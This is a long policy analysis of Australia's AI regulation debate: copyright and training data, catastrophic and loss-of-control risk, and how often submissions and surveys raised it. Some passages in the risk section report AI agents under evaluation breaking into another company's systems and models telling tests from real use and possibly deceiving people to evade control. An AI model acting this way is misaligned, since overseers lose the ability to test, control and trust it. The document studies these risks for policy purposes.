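People on both sides have overstated how much American law settles. A copyright advisory group for schools and technical colleges told a Senate inquiry that American law allows training on copyrighted material, according to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). But fair use gives developers a defence to argue rather than permission, and the Australian Society of Authors (2025) noted that the outcome of nearly all the American lawsuits against AI developers was still unclear.

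### The creators' case

Copyright Agency's *Government releases interim report on safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists the agency itself, the Australian Society of Authors (ASA), the Australian Publishers Association, the National Association for the Visual Arts and the media union MEAA among the organisations that made submissions. The ASA warned of copyright infringement and weaker rights for authors, but also saw "new opportunities and efficiencies" in AI, according to Books+Publishing's *ASA makes submission to inquiry on safe and responsible AI*.

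The Australian Society of Authors soon had much better evidence. In September 2023, *The Atlantic* published a way to search Books3, a dataset of about 183,000 books that developers had used to train AI. Within days, more than 150 authors told the society that they had found their books in it. They had not known their books were there. This shows that developers had copied Australian books without asking, but not how much money authors lost.

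Copyright Agency (2023) argued that Australia's copyright system already encouraged innovation, including innovation that builds on other people's work. It wanted the government to require AI developers to disclose the content they use, partly because this would help owners sell licences. The Australia Institute also asked for disclosure. In this report's terms, Copyright Agency treated unlicensed training as a regulable harm, because it wanted to keep existing copyright law and add a disclosure requirement to make that law enforceable.

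Arts Law, a legal service for artists, criticised the discussion paper for ignoring AI's effects on First Nations creators and on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property. This term covers a community's traditional designs, stories and knowledge. Copyright usually protects the work of an identifiable author for a limited time, so it may not protect a design that a community has passed down for centuries. A developer could then train a model to imitate that design without breaching copyright.

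The main weakness in the creators' position is that Australian copyright law does not normally cover copying done overseas. The Australian Society of Authors said that training on its members' books would have been unlawful in Australia, but accepted that copyright law applies where the copying takes place. If a company copied a Melbourne novelist's book in California, the novelist would normally have to rely on American law, probably in an American court. Keeping Australian law as it is therefore protects a right that many authors cannot use against the largest developers.

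The same point weakens one of the creators' arguments. York Park Group quotes the Australian Writers' Guild as saying that an exception would "retroactively legalise the theft" of creators' work by foreign companies. An Australian exception could not legalise any copying those companies did overseas. It would mainly affect copying that developers do in Australia.

### The developers' case

In a submission to a review of copyright enforcement before the AI consultation, Google had already asked the government to consider a fair dealing exception for text and data mining, InnovationAus reported. Without one, Google said, companies would continue to develop AI in countries such as the United States, Singapore and Japan, and then export the products to Australia.

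Government Career reports that, in the AI consultation, Google wanted a system that allows fair use of copyrighted material and warned that Australia could lose talent and international investment if the legal uncertainty continued. Scott Farquhar, the chair of the Tech Council, similarly argued in 2025 that changing copyright law could bring billions of dollars of foreign investment into the country.

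Some supporters of more flexible copyright law did not sell AI. Schools, universities and libraries also copy material for analysis, and a researcher studying thousands of old newspapers may be unable to find and pay every copyright owner. A fair dealing exception limited to non-commercial research would help that researcher without granting Google's request.

Google's account of exports implies that if companies trained their products elsewhere, Australians would still get them, but Australia would lose the training and the jobs and data centres that go with it. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade, a figure that Mallesons also cites. Most of that value would come from using AI, and an Australian hospital can use a model trained in Texas. The forecast is therefore a poor measure of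 what a copyright exception would be worth.

### What the government did with the issue

In its interim response, the government counted unauthorised use of intellectual property as a harm but proposed no guardrail against it. It referred instead to ongoing copyright work by the Attorney-General's Department and IP Australia, the agency that administers patents and trade marks.

The Attorney-General had set up a forum for that work in December 2023. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)*, from the Attorney-General's Department, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, the Tech Council, Copyright Agency and the authors' society among the forum's members. About half of the 20 steering committee members represent creators, publishers, broadcasters or the bodies that collect their royalties. The department asked the group about training data in May 2024 and about transparency that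 September.

In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended that the law require technology companies to reveal which copyrighted works they had used and prove that they had licensed and paid for them, according to AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright pirates*.

The developers came closest to getting their exception in August 2025, when the Productivity Commission asked for views on a fair dealing exception for text and data mining in an interim report (Simpsons, *Australian Government rules out text and data mining exception for AI training*). According to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*, the commission reasoned that allowing text and data mining would support research, innovation and later creative work while balancing the interests of copyright owners.

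On 26 October 2025, the government ruled out the exception. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, the new Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said an exception would let developers use Australian work "for free and without permission". That description fits a broad exception better than the one the commission had raised, which would still have required the use to be fair.

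Rowland left some changes open by asking the reference group to examine paid collective licensing, the copyright status of material made with AI, and a possible small claims forum. The forum would have done little for writers whose books were in Books3, because the department described it as a way to deal with infringement in AI output, not in training.

The Productivity Commission dropped its proposal in December. Ashurst's *AI and Copyright* summarises the final report's advice as "wait, monitor, and review". The commission found that developers were already buying licences for many types of material, and concluded that the government should not interfere with this market. ARIA (2025), the recording industry's association, welcomed that conclusion. The commission added that most deals so far involved valuable works and established owners, such as news companies and large book publishers.

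### The 2026 proposals

AI companies continued to press for a change to copyright law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked to meet the Treasurer in April 2026 to discuss barriers to training AI in Australia, "particularly copyright reform", according to briefing notes quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*. So (2026) reported in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that companies were offering a fund for creators by July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, found the governing Labor Party split over whether to grant a copyright exemption in return for billions of dollars of data centres.

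The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to settle the matter in a speech on 15 July. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) reported that he said no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", including control over the price.

Two months later, independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential government documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the two proposals they contained. Under the first, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that its owner had not digitally protected. Under the second, developers would make deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, which could also license the work of non-members. The table compares these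 proposals with the main alternatives.

| Arrangement | Can the owner refuse? | Who receives payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing, as now | Yes | Owners who agree to a deal |
| Broad text and data mining exception | No, unless the law adds an opt-out | Nobody |
| Statutory licence | No | Owners, at a rate set under the law |
| First 2026 proposal: training after enough deals | Only by protecting the work digitally | Rights companies with deals |
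| Second 2026 proposal: extended collective licence | Only by protecting the work digitally | Collecting societies, for members and non-members |

The opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". This fairly describes how the first proposal would treat a copyright owner who has no deal, but it is less accurate for the second, under which developers would pay for a licence.

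An opt-out is also hard to use. News Media Alliance (2026) and dozens of other organisations told Albanese that registries were burdensome and that robots.txt, a file in which website owners ask automated visitors to stay away, was unworkable. If a cartoonist adds this file to her own website but fans have posted her cartoons on 50 others, a developer can still collect her work from those sites because she does not control them.

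The same organisations said the options would clearly violate Australia's copyright treaties, which allow only limited exceptions. This was premature because the government had not released any draft legislation, as the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) acknowledged two weeks later. The European Union, which has signed the main treaties, already allows commercial text and data mining unless owners opt out. A former chair of Australia's competition regulator also warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). He preferred licensing negotiations or court intervention.

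In late November, a parliamentary inquiry backed finding a new way to pay artists whose work developers use for training. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the opposition supported the change but the music industry did not. On 4 December, the government was still considering several models, including an opt-out, according to The Point's *'Disbelief and anger'* (2026). More than 400 people in cartooning and comics had signed, in four days, a letter against weaker copyright.

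### Lost investment, lost income and entitlement

The evidence from 2026 on whether copyright law drives investment away from Australia is mixed. Information Age reports that OpenAI had agreed to become the first major customer of a large Australian data centre, and that Anthropic had signed a deal to lease part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland. Both companies made these deals while the law was unchanged, so it did not keep them out of the country. But Anthropic was expected to use the site to run its models, not to train them, and an OpenAI executive said the company was not ready to discuss local training until Australia dealt with copyright. The law probably keeps some training work out of Australia, though companies negotiating for an exemption have a reason to exaggerate how much.

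Lost income is also a question of fact, but it is harder to establish. A creator may lose a licence fee, or lose customers to a model that produces similar work. In *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) asked 419 authors and illustrators whether they consented to training and how much they would need to be paid. Their answers help to show what creators want for their work, but not what developers would have paid. If most licences go to large publishers, as the Productivity Commission found, many individual authors might earn nothing even when everyone obeys the law. A compulsory fund might not pay them much either. For example, if developers paid $50 million a year and 100,000 creators shared it equally, each would get $500.

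A missing licence fee only counts as a loss if the creator was entitled to charge one, so better figures would not end the dispute. Developers who think finding patterns in published work should be free do not accept that they owe anything. Creators think they have the right to refuse, even if the use does not reduce their sales. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, was willing to negotiate a price for training in Australia, but an artist who objects to AI imitating her style may not want to license her work at any price.

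Rowland has argued that AI companies are already taking Australian work and that most creators cannot afford to sue them overseas, which is a practical case for a scheme that pays them something. Jess Harwood, one of the cartoonists, told The Point that such a scheme was like abolishing criminal law because crime still exists, and offering people a few dollars when someone steals their car. Her comparison depends on unlicensed training being theft, which developers dispute, but Albanese had also used the word "theft" in July. He had also promised artists control over the price, but a collective licence would give that control to a collecting society unless the artist opted out.

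## The case for regulating catastrophic and loss-of-control risk

Some submitters worried that training might produce dangerous models, such as one that could help someone start a pandemic, or one that people could no longer correct or stop. They argued roughly that AI is becoming more capable very quickly, and that developers can't reliably predict what an advanced model will be able to do, or make it do only what they intend. They said that some of the harm it might cause would be irreversible, and that the government should plan for such harm even though nobody knows how likely it is.

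A charity, the signatories of an open letter, a research institute and OpenAI used this argument in 2023. Much of their reasoning was the same, but they asked for very different things.

### Why they expected dangerous models

Gradient Institute's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) gives the most detailed account of the danger. Gradient is an independent non-profit that researches AI safety and audits organisations' AI systems. It explained that developers train a language model with more computing power and then find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities one by one. A model trained with perhaps a thousand times more computing power may be able to unscramble words or hold a conversation in Farsi. Developers could therefore keep improving their models by buying more chips, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

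Gradient thought these abilities appear suddenly, but the argument also holds if they improve gradually, because an ability nobody thought to test for would be just as dangerous.

Gradient cited research finding that language models could already help people make chemical weapons and pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and other research suggesting that models might make cyberattacks easier or become extremely persuasive. Its evidence on loss of control was weaker. It referred to "growing theoretical evidence" that advanced models could learn to deceive people and so evade their control.

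In its October 2023 submission to the New South Wales AI inquiry, Good Ancestors Policy, a charity that works to reduce existential risk, described a study in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explained how to get help producing them. The charity did not compare this with what the students could have found through a search engine, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots added.

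Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but Gradient warned that a clean result does not prove the model safe. Nobody can know how a model will respond to a prompt, the text a user enters, until someone tries it. A model that works with 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10^47 possible prompts of ten pieces each. A developer who tested a billion of them every second for a century would get through about 3 × 10^18. Most of the untested prompts would be gibberish, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but many real prompts are also far longer than ten pieces. Gradient added that allowing only tested prompts would turn the model into a lookup table, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

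Some disasters are irreversible, so rules that apply only after the harm, such as compensation, come too late. Compensation could not bring back people killed by an engineered pandemic, and the company responsible would probably be unable to pay it. The government would have to prevent even the first such disaster.

Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra who supported the open letter, said she did not know whether AI was an existential risk but thought "common-sense mitigations" were worthwhile just in case. An invented example shows why precautions could be worthwhile even against an unlikely disaster. If there were a one in 1,000 chance that, within ten years, someone would use AI to cause a disaster that killed a million Australians, it would probably never happen, but the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, or 100 a year. Governments spend money to prevent smaller losses than that.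 Nobody had a reliable estimate of the actual risk.

This reasoning supports modest precautions much better than drastic ones. Funding safety research may be sensible even if the danger is remote. A ban on training the largest models needs a stronger argument, because the country would give up benefits that are more certain than the harm.

### What they asked for

Good Ancestors feared that the government was disregarding catastrophic risk in pursuit of economic benefit. As Good Ancestors Policy summarised its federal submission, it asked the government to:

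- acknowledge that AI might pose catastrophic and existential risks
- manage present harms such as biased algorithms, worsening ones such as personalised scams, and new ones such as "rogue AIs"
- lead and join international agreements on AI risks
- pay for safety research, improve expertise in government and set up an Australian laboratory to assess and build safe models
- make sure that the legal system holds people accountable for harm caused by AI

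The charity also supported the open letter that the campaign Australians for AI Safety addressed to the minister, Ed Husic, in July 2023. In a radio report for The Wire on 21 July, Mulheron (2023) said Husic had dismissed such warnings as "darkly negative". The signatories asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside better-known risks, work with other countries on governance, and support safety research, according to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post on an online forum.

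Australians for AI Safety's media release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, described the signatories as individuals and organisations from across the range of Australian AI expertise. One signatory, Deakin University AI professor Richard Dazeley, thought it was unsafe to release increasingly advanced systems before people had the tools to analyse and monitor them.

None of the letter's four requests was for a binding Australian rule, so by this report's definition the signatories as a group did not treat catastrophic risk as a regulable harm. However, international governance might eventually lead to binding rules, and Dazeley himself wanted regulation to require transparency. Good Ancestors wanted legal accountability, so it did treat catastrophic risk as regulable. By October it had gone much further, telling the New South Wales inquiry that the state should keep out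 new frontier models unless developers could show that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely. It also thought that if developers did not regulate themselves robustly, the state should consider making it a crime to create or use AI with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards.

Gradient Institute wanted binding rules from the start. It recommended applying existing law to ordinary uses of AI and updating that law where necessary. It wanted Australia to help develop safety standards for frontier models and ways to check compliance, promote international agreements to apply the standards, and enforce them at home. Countries could enforce the standards through licences and liability. A new expert body would advise Australia's existing regulators and might also enforce the frontier rules.

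Gradient also thought developers should have to show that a frontier model poses no danger to public safety before releasing it, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe. But by its own account, testing might miss a dangerous ability, so no developer could prove that a model has none. The rule would then keep every frontier model off the market, although Gradient said it did not want to ban them all. It also referred to an "acceptable risk threshold", which is more workable, but someone would have to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.

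Unusually for a company, OpenAI asked for its own future products to be licensed. According to HSF Kramer, it told the Australian consultation that companies should make voluntary commitments while governments worked on regulation, and that future generations of foundation models should need registration and licences. OpenAI had explained the idea to a US agency on 12 June in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), and its chief executive, Altman (2023), supported it in written answers to the US Senate.

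Under registration, a developer might have to tell the government about a training run that it expected to produce a highly capable model, which would help officials keep up with progress. Licensing would go further by requiring a developer to get a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". The developer could also have to assess the risks before release and adopt strong security. Companies that rent out computing power might also need licences, which would make it harder to train a large model in secret. OpenAI compared licensing with the licences that governments already require in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking, but acknowledged that many design questions remained open.

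Members of the public made similar arguments. Good Ancestors ran workshops to help people write submissions, supported by organisers in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. About 50 people had attended by the time the letter came out. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, roughly 70% of them said they would have been unlikely to make a submission without the workshops.

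An individual who prepared a submission with the AI Safety Melbourne community criticised the government for never defining "safe and responsible AI". The submitter called AI *ethical* if it respects people's rights, *aligned* if it does what its creators intend, and *safe* only if it is both. Hiring software that favours men because the employer wants it to would be aligned but unethical. A model trained on fair and properly obtained data might be ethical and still pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Most submissions about bias or privacy concerned whether AI is ethical in this sense, and better data would not solve the alignment problem.

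The same submitter made the strictest proposals, including permits for advanced AI, immediate shutdown of any system that showed signs of catastrophic risk, and a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The government could adjust the limit as safety research progressed.

### Why a ranking of uses misses the danger

The government's draft tiers ranked AI by how organisations use it, but a general-purpose model can have many uses. Suppose a retailer uses a language model to direct shoppers to the right service, a school uses it to assess students, and a council uses it to direct residents to emergency services. The draft would put the retailer's use in the low tier and the other two in the medium tier. Each organisation would assess its own use, so all three could follow every rule without having a reason to check whether the model could help someone design a pathogen.

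The government could instead rank a model by its most dangerous possible use. A retailer that used the model in a shopping assistant would then have top-tier duties, even though it could not inspect or retrain the model.

Gradient Institute proposed treating *application risk* and *development risk* separately. Application risk arises from using AI for a particular purpose, and the law that already governs that purpose can usually deal with it. Development risk exists before anyone has chosen a purpose, so the government has to control it while developers are building the model. Gradient pointed out that Australia already regulates medicines, genetically modified organisms and nuclear facilities at their source. Good Ancestors made much the same proposal to New South Wales, asking the state to add a "second axis" to its risk assessments to cover the dangers an AI system poses regardless of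 its use.

UNSW Allens Hub's test for regulating a technology is that the harm should come from the technology itself. Development risk meets this test because the dangerous ability arises during training. On ordinary uses of AI, Gradient largely agreed with the academics who preferred to reform existing law, and it referred the government to the ADM+S submission for more on application risk.

Narrow AI, which does only one kind of task, can be dangerous outside the application it was designed for. Good Ancestors described a 2022 experiment in which an AI system meant for finding new drugs designed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, some of them identical to known chemical weapons. This example weakens Gradient's distinction, which assumed that the risks of narrow AI stay within its intended application. A rule that covered only frontier models would not have applied to the drug-discovery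 system.

A rule about capability also needs a way to decide which models it covers before anyone knows what they can do. OpenAI thought computing power was a promising basis, and the Melbourne submitter's limit also relied on it. Officials can measure computing power in advance, but it has become a less reliable guide to capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly came from refining models after their initial training and giving them more computing power when people use them. A limit based only on training would miss some of these improvements.

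The government came closer to Gradient's position in its 2024 paper on mandatory guardrails. According to Good Ancestors Policy's *Mandatory Guardrails*, the government acknowledged in that paper that catastrophic harm was possible and discussed loss of control.

### Speculation and distraction

Shortly before the consultation opened, AI researchers and executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Information Age's *Does AI pose the same threat as nuclear war* reported that digital ethicists and researchers, including Professor Tim Miller, dismissed such warnings as hype that ignored the technology's real dangers.

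In 2023, loss of control was much more open to the charge of speculation than misuse was. Researchers had already got models to give dangerous information, whereas Gradient itself called the evidence that models might evade control theoretical. Supporters of regulation could reply that evidence was lacking partly because too little testing had been done, and that compulsory tests would show whether the worry was justified.

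Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has strengthened the factual case for regulating these risks, though it has not established how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues found that by late 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still thought existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape everyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for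 AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that the main conditions for loss of control had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the agents, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Yoshua Bengio chaired the earlier report and co-chairs the panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

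Digital Rights Watch also complained that focusing on catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. This complaint would hold even if the risk were real, because ministers and regulators have limited time. But Good Ancestors also listed misinformation and biased algorithms as risks, and the letter's signatories asked for catastrophic risks to receive attention alongside others. Kimberlee Weatherall, who led the ADM+S submission on present harms, also contributed to Gradient's submission.

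Some of the proposed measures would also serve both purposes. Gradient's expert body could advise on frontier models and help a discrimination regulator understand hiring software, and clearer liability would help people harmed by either. Other measures would compete for money. A laboratory that tests whether models can design pathogens would do little to identify biased hiring tools, so a government asked to do both would still have to decide how to divide the budget.

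### Whether Australian rules would make a difference

Australia was not training frontier models in 2023, so a licence to train one might have had no applicants. The Melbourne submitter accepted that the country would probably remain a consumer of such models for the foreseeable future. According to iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, the discussion paper described Australia as a small, open economy that needed rules that harmonised with other countries'.

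Australia could still ban the sale of unsafe models to Australians, as Good Ancestors proposed for New South Wales. This would help with harms that happen where people use a model, but it would do little about a pandemic, because someone overseas could use the model to make a pathogen that spreads to Australia.

For this reason, Gradient Institute emphasised international agreements most. It suggested that Australia sponsor a resolution at the UN General Assembly and develop tests that other countries could use. Its two precedents were the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits civilian nuclear power. It also cited research suggesting that countries might find it easier to check compliance with an AI agreement than with a nuclear one. These precedents show that countries can agree to restrict a useful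 technology, but not that Australia could persuade the United States and China to restrict AI, since neither depends on Australia for it.

In November 2023, Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, together with the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States and China. In *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Husic presented it as a commitment to safe, trustworthy and responsible AI. Signing partly met the letter's request for international work, but the declaration is a statement of principles and does not require developers to test their models.

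### Whether licensing protects large firms

A company that already leads the market may welcome rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. Gradient supported licensing but said international standards must not stifle competition or help the leading laboratories strengthen their position, and it cited an essay about the danger of concentrating power. OpenAI also said new rules should let all companies compete fairly, though it had an obvious interest in how governments defined "fairly".

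The cost of a licence may matter less than it seems. According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. If the safety assessment for a US$500 million model cost US$5 million, it would add 1% to the cost. A start-up that built an app on someone else's model would not need a licence. The burden would be much heavier if new methods let a small company train an equally capable model for US$10 million, because the same assessment would then add 50%.

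OpenAI's wording might even have helped its rivals. The company wanted licences for models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, so if regulators accepted that its current model was safe, a competitor could arguably build an equally capable one without a licence. That would increase competition at the expense of safety, since two equally capable models can have very different safeguards. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every developer above a certain level of capability to test its own model, but the companies catching up with OpenAI would then have to pay for tests too.

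## How often catastrophic risk was raised, left out or dismissed

Nobody appears to have published a count of the submissions that raised catastrophic risk or left it out. Aaronson and Moreno sorted the 447 published submissions by who wrote them, not by the harms they named, and the Australian Government did not report in its interim response how many submissions raised each harm. A few submitters did ask for rules on catastrophic risk, but nobody has established whether any dismissed it.

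### What a count would involve

The submissions are online in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*, so someone could still count how many raise, omit or dismiss catastrophic risk. One method is to search each submission for "existential", "extinction", "catastrophic", "loss of control" and "frontier", read the passage around each hit, and sort the submission into one of four classes: it calls for binding rules on catastrophic risk, mentions the risk without calling for rules, does not mention it, or dismisses it as unreal or not worth the government's attention.

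Searching for keywords without reading the submissions would miss some that raised catastrophic risk and produce false matches in others. z0u (2023), the individual who wrote with help from AI Safety Melbourne, wanted the government to consider banning AI systems with a "nontrivial chance of posing catastrophic risks to civilization". The submission contains "catastrophic" and "existential" but none of the other three search terms, so anyone who searched only for "frontier" or "loss of control" would wrongly conclude that it didn't mention catastrophic risk. A search for "frontier" also matches the first line of Electronic Frontiers Australia's submission, but only because that line is the organisation's name.

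The table sorts five submissions whose position is reasonably clear from the text, the submitter's summary or someone else's account. The numbers in brackets are Aaronson and Moreno's totals for each group.

| Class | Individuals (161) | Firms (106) | Research bodies and think tanks (66) | Non-profits (65) | Trade associations (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for rules | 1: z0u | 1: OpenAI | 1: Gradient Institute | 1: Good Ancestors Policy | None known |
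| Mentions it only | None known | None known | None known | 1: Digital Rights Watch | None known |
| Silent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dismisses it | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

Two entries in the first row are debatable. OpenAI asked for registration and licensing of future foundation models, but it explained its reasons most fully in an American filing. Good Ancestors asked for a legal system that holds people accountable for any harm AI causes, catastrophic or not. A stricter reader would move both to the second row.

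Of the submissions, Digital Rights Watch's came closest to dismissing catastrophic risk. It urged the government not to let speculation about the far future distract it from harms that had already happened. That argument is about priorities and doesn't rule out a catastrophe. Clearer dismissals came from outside the submissions. Husic called warnings of catastrophe "darkly negative", and some researchers told journalists the warnings were hype.

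The table covers only five of the 447 submissions, about 1%, and they are not a random sample, so it cannot show what share of all submissions raised, left out or dismissed catastrophic risk. People who take the risk seriously tend to publicise what they wrote about it, while organisations that never considered it have no reason to say so. Four of the five asked for rules, but that is not evidence of what the other 442 wanted.

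Even a full count of the submissions that raised catastrophic risk would be harder to interpret because Good Ancestors ran workshops to help people write submissions. About 50 people had attended by late July. If 40 of them sent a submission, they would make up a quarter of the individuals and 9% of all published submissions, and most of them might not have written without the help. A high count among individuals would then partly reflect how well one charity had organised its supporters, which is a reason not to treat the individuals as a sample of the public. There was nothing improper about the workshops, and Copyright Agency had also told its members about the consultation.

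A random sample of submissions would at least support an estimate of how many raised catastrophic risk. If ten in a sample of 100 from the 447 did, the true share would probably be between 5% and 15%. But only six or seven of the 100 would come from trade associations, so comparing interest groups would require reading nearly all the submissions.

### Catastrophic harms at the output stage

The Australian Government wrote in its interim response that submissions "most commonly identified the risk of catastrophic and unforeseen harms" at the stage when a model produces its output, "compared to earlier stages". This sentence closes the government's account of how harms arise during data collection, training, release and output, and it compares those stages with one another. It does not compare catastrophe with bias, scams or any other kind of harm, or give the number of submissions that raised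 catastrophic risk.

Suppose 30 of the 510 submissions mentioned catastrophic or unforeseen harms, and 20 of those placed them at the output stage, seven at training and three at data collection. The government's sentence would be true even though the other 480 submissions didn't mention such harms, and it would still be true if 300 submissions had complained about bias.

The sentence also combines catastrophic harms with unforeseen ones, which may be small. The best stage to prevent a harm may not be the stage at which it appears, as Gradient Institute's case for controlling development implies. The government partly recognised this when it noted that data collection and training influence what happens at output.

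Other passages in the interim response are better evidence that catastrophic risk came up, but they don't show how many submissions raised it either. The government wrote that "many" submissions emphasised systemic risks, but these could include a submission that worried only about fake images that are cheap to make. It also wrote that many suggested ex ante rules, particularly for high-risk settings and frontier models, but these could include one that wanted testing only for hiring software.

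University of Queensland researchers Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) give a similar impression in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*. They listed biased decisions, misinformation that weakens trust in democratic institutions, and inequality caused by unemployment as risks that submissions described. They added that "some" people feared a global catastrophe or human extinction, but did not make clear whether they meant submitters. They were arguing for more attention to catastrophic risk, so they had good reason to mention it if that risk had dominated the submissions.

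### Why a submitter might leave it out

The consultation questions made catastrophic risk easy to skip. Reset.Tech Australia answered only three of the 20, those on transparency, whether it supported a risk-based approach and whether that approach should be compulsory. All three can be answered fully without naming a particular catastrophe. But Reset.Tech also gave general feedback, where it could raise anything else it considered urgent.

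z0u raised catastrophic risk in answer to the questions about gaps in the law, transparency and bans, and again in answer to the one about the risk-based approach. The questions therefore did not prevent anyone from discussing it, but z0u had gone looking for places to do so. A submitter who simply responded to the government's proposals would have spent the time on credit checks, chatbots and surgical robots.

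Submitters might also have left out AI-designed pathogens and attacks on power grids because the government had excluded national security from the consultation. This probably explains only some of the omissions, since many submitters discussed security anyway.

Limited expertise is another likely reason for leaving out catastrophic risk. In *Discussion Paper Submission*, which is in the Queensland University of Technology's online repository, the researchers say they drew on their knowledge of privacy, public law and digital technologies. A privacy lawyer has no special insight into whether a model might evade human control and may sensibly leave that question to others. auDA, which administers Australia's .au internet domain, begins its list of suggestions in *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* by asking for definitions to be aligned with those of like-minded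 countries. The summaries of these two submissions don't show whether the full texts mention catastrophic risk, but it would be surprising if such organisations led with it.

Some submitters presumably left out catastrophic risk because they did not believe in it. The lack of known dismissals is only weak evidence against this, since few people would devote a page of a submission to a danger they consider imaginary. But omitting the risk is also only weak evidence of disbelief. Kimberlee Weatherall contributed to both the ADM+S and Gradient submissions, so anyone who inferred her opinion of catastrophic risk from the ADM+S submission alone could easily have been misled.

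Comparing the 2023 submissions with those to the government's 2024 consultation on mandatory guardrails could help separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have done so. Good Ancestors Policy noted that this time the government raised catastrophic harm itself. If organisations that were silent on the subject in 2023 then discussed it, the 2023 questions were probably the reason for their silence. Otherwise, a lack of expertise or disbelief in the risk would be more likely.

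### What Australians said when asked directly

Noetel and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,141 Australians in January and February 2024, about six months after the consultation closed. Of these, 80% thought preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The survey question used the word "extinction", which is stronger than "catastrophic risks", and its wording was based on the statement that AI researchers and executives signed in 2023.

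This does not show that the submissions misrepresented the public. The researchers described the risk and asked people whether they agreed, whereas submitters had to think of it themselves and write about it. Respondents could also agree that the risk should be a global priority without having to give up a new medicine, a pay rise or action on another risk.

The researchers also asked respondents to choose only three priorities for the government. Preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" came first, but people who chose it were not necessarily thinking of a global disaster, since a fatal accident with a self-driving car is also a dangerous outcome. At least a quarter of respondents chose a separate option, preventing human extinction. That share may be a better guide than the 80% to how many Australians put extinction among their top priorities.

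Survey respondents worried least about surveillance and bias in automated decisions, two of the harms that rights groups had stressed most in 2023. This may be partly because a national survey gives little weight to harms that fall heavily on a few people. Australians who have received a false welfare debt, for example, would be a tiny part of any national sample. A fund that supports the effective altruism movement paid for the survey, which is a reason to look closely at the wording, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

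The project's next survey also produced a figure of 80%, but for a different question. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% of 933 Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This question did include a trade-off, but it also told people to assume a 5% risk, which many experts would dispute. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to November 2025. Neither article includes the global-priority question, so they do not show whether opinion on it has changed.

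Noetel also found that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He compared this with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and calculated that AI was at least 4,000 times riskier than the public would accept. That figure depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, and respondents who wanted AI to be as safe as a plane may have been thinking of something like a driverless car rather than a catastrophe. The survey is stronger evidence of public views on regulation. When forced to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much.

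Other pollsters asked different questions and got very different results. Roy Morgan (2025) asked by text message whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. The Australian National University asked people to rate 15 threats to the country, as Canberra Daily reported.

| Survey | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
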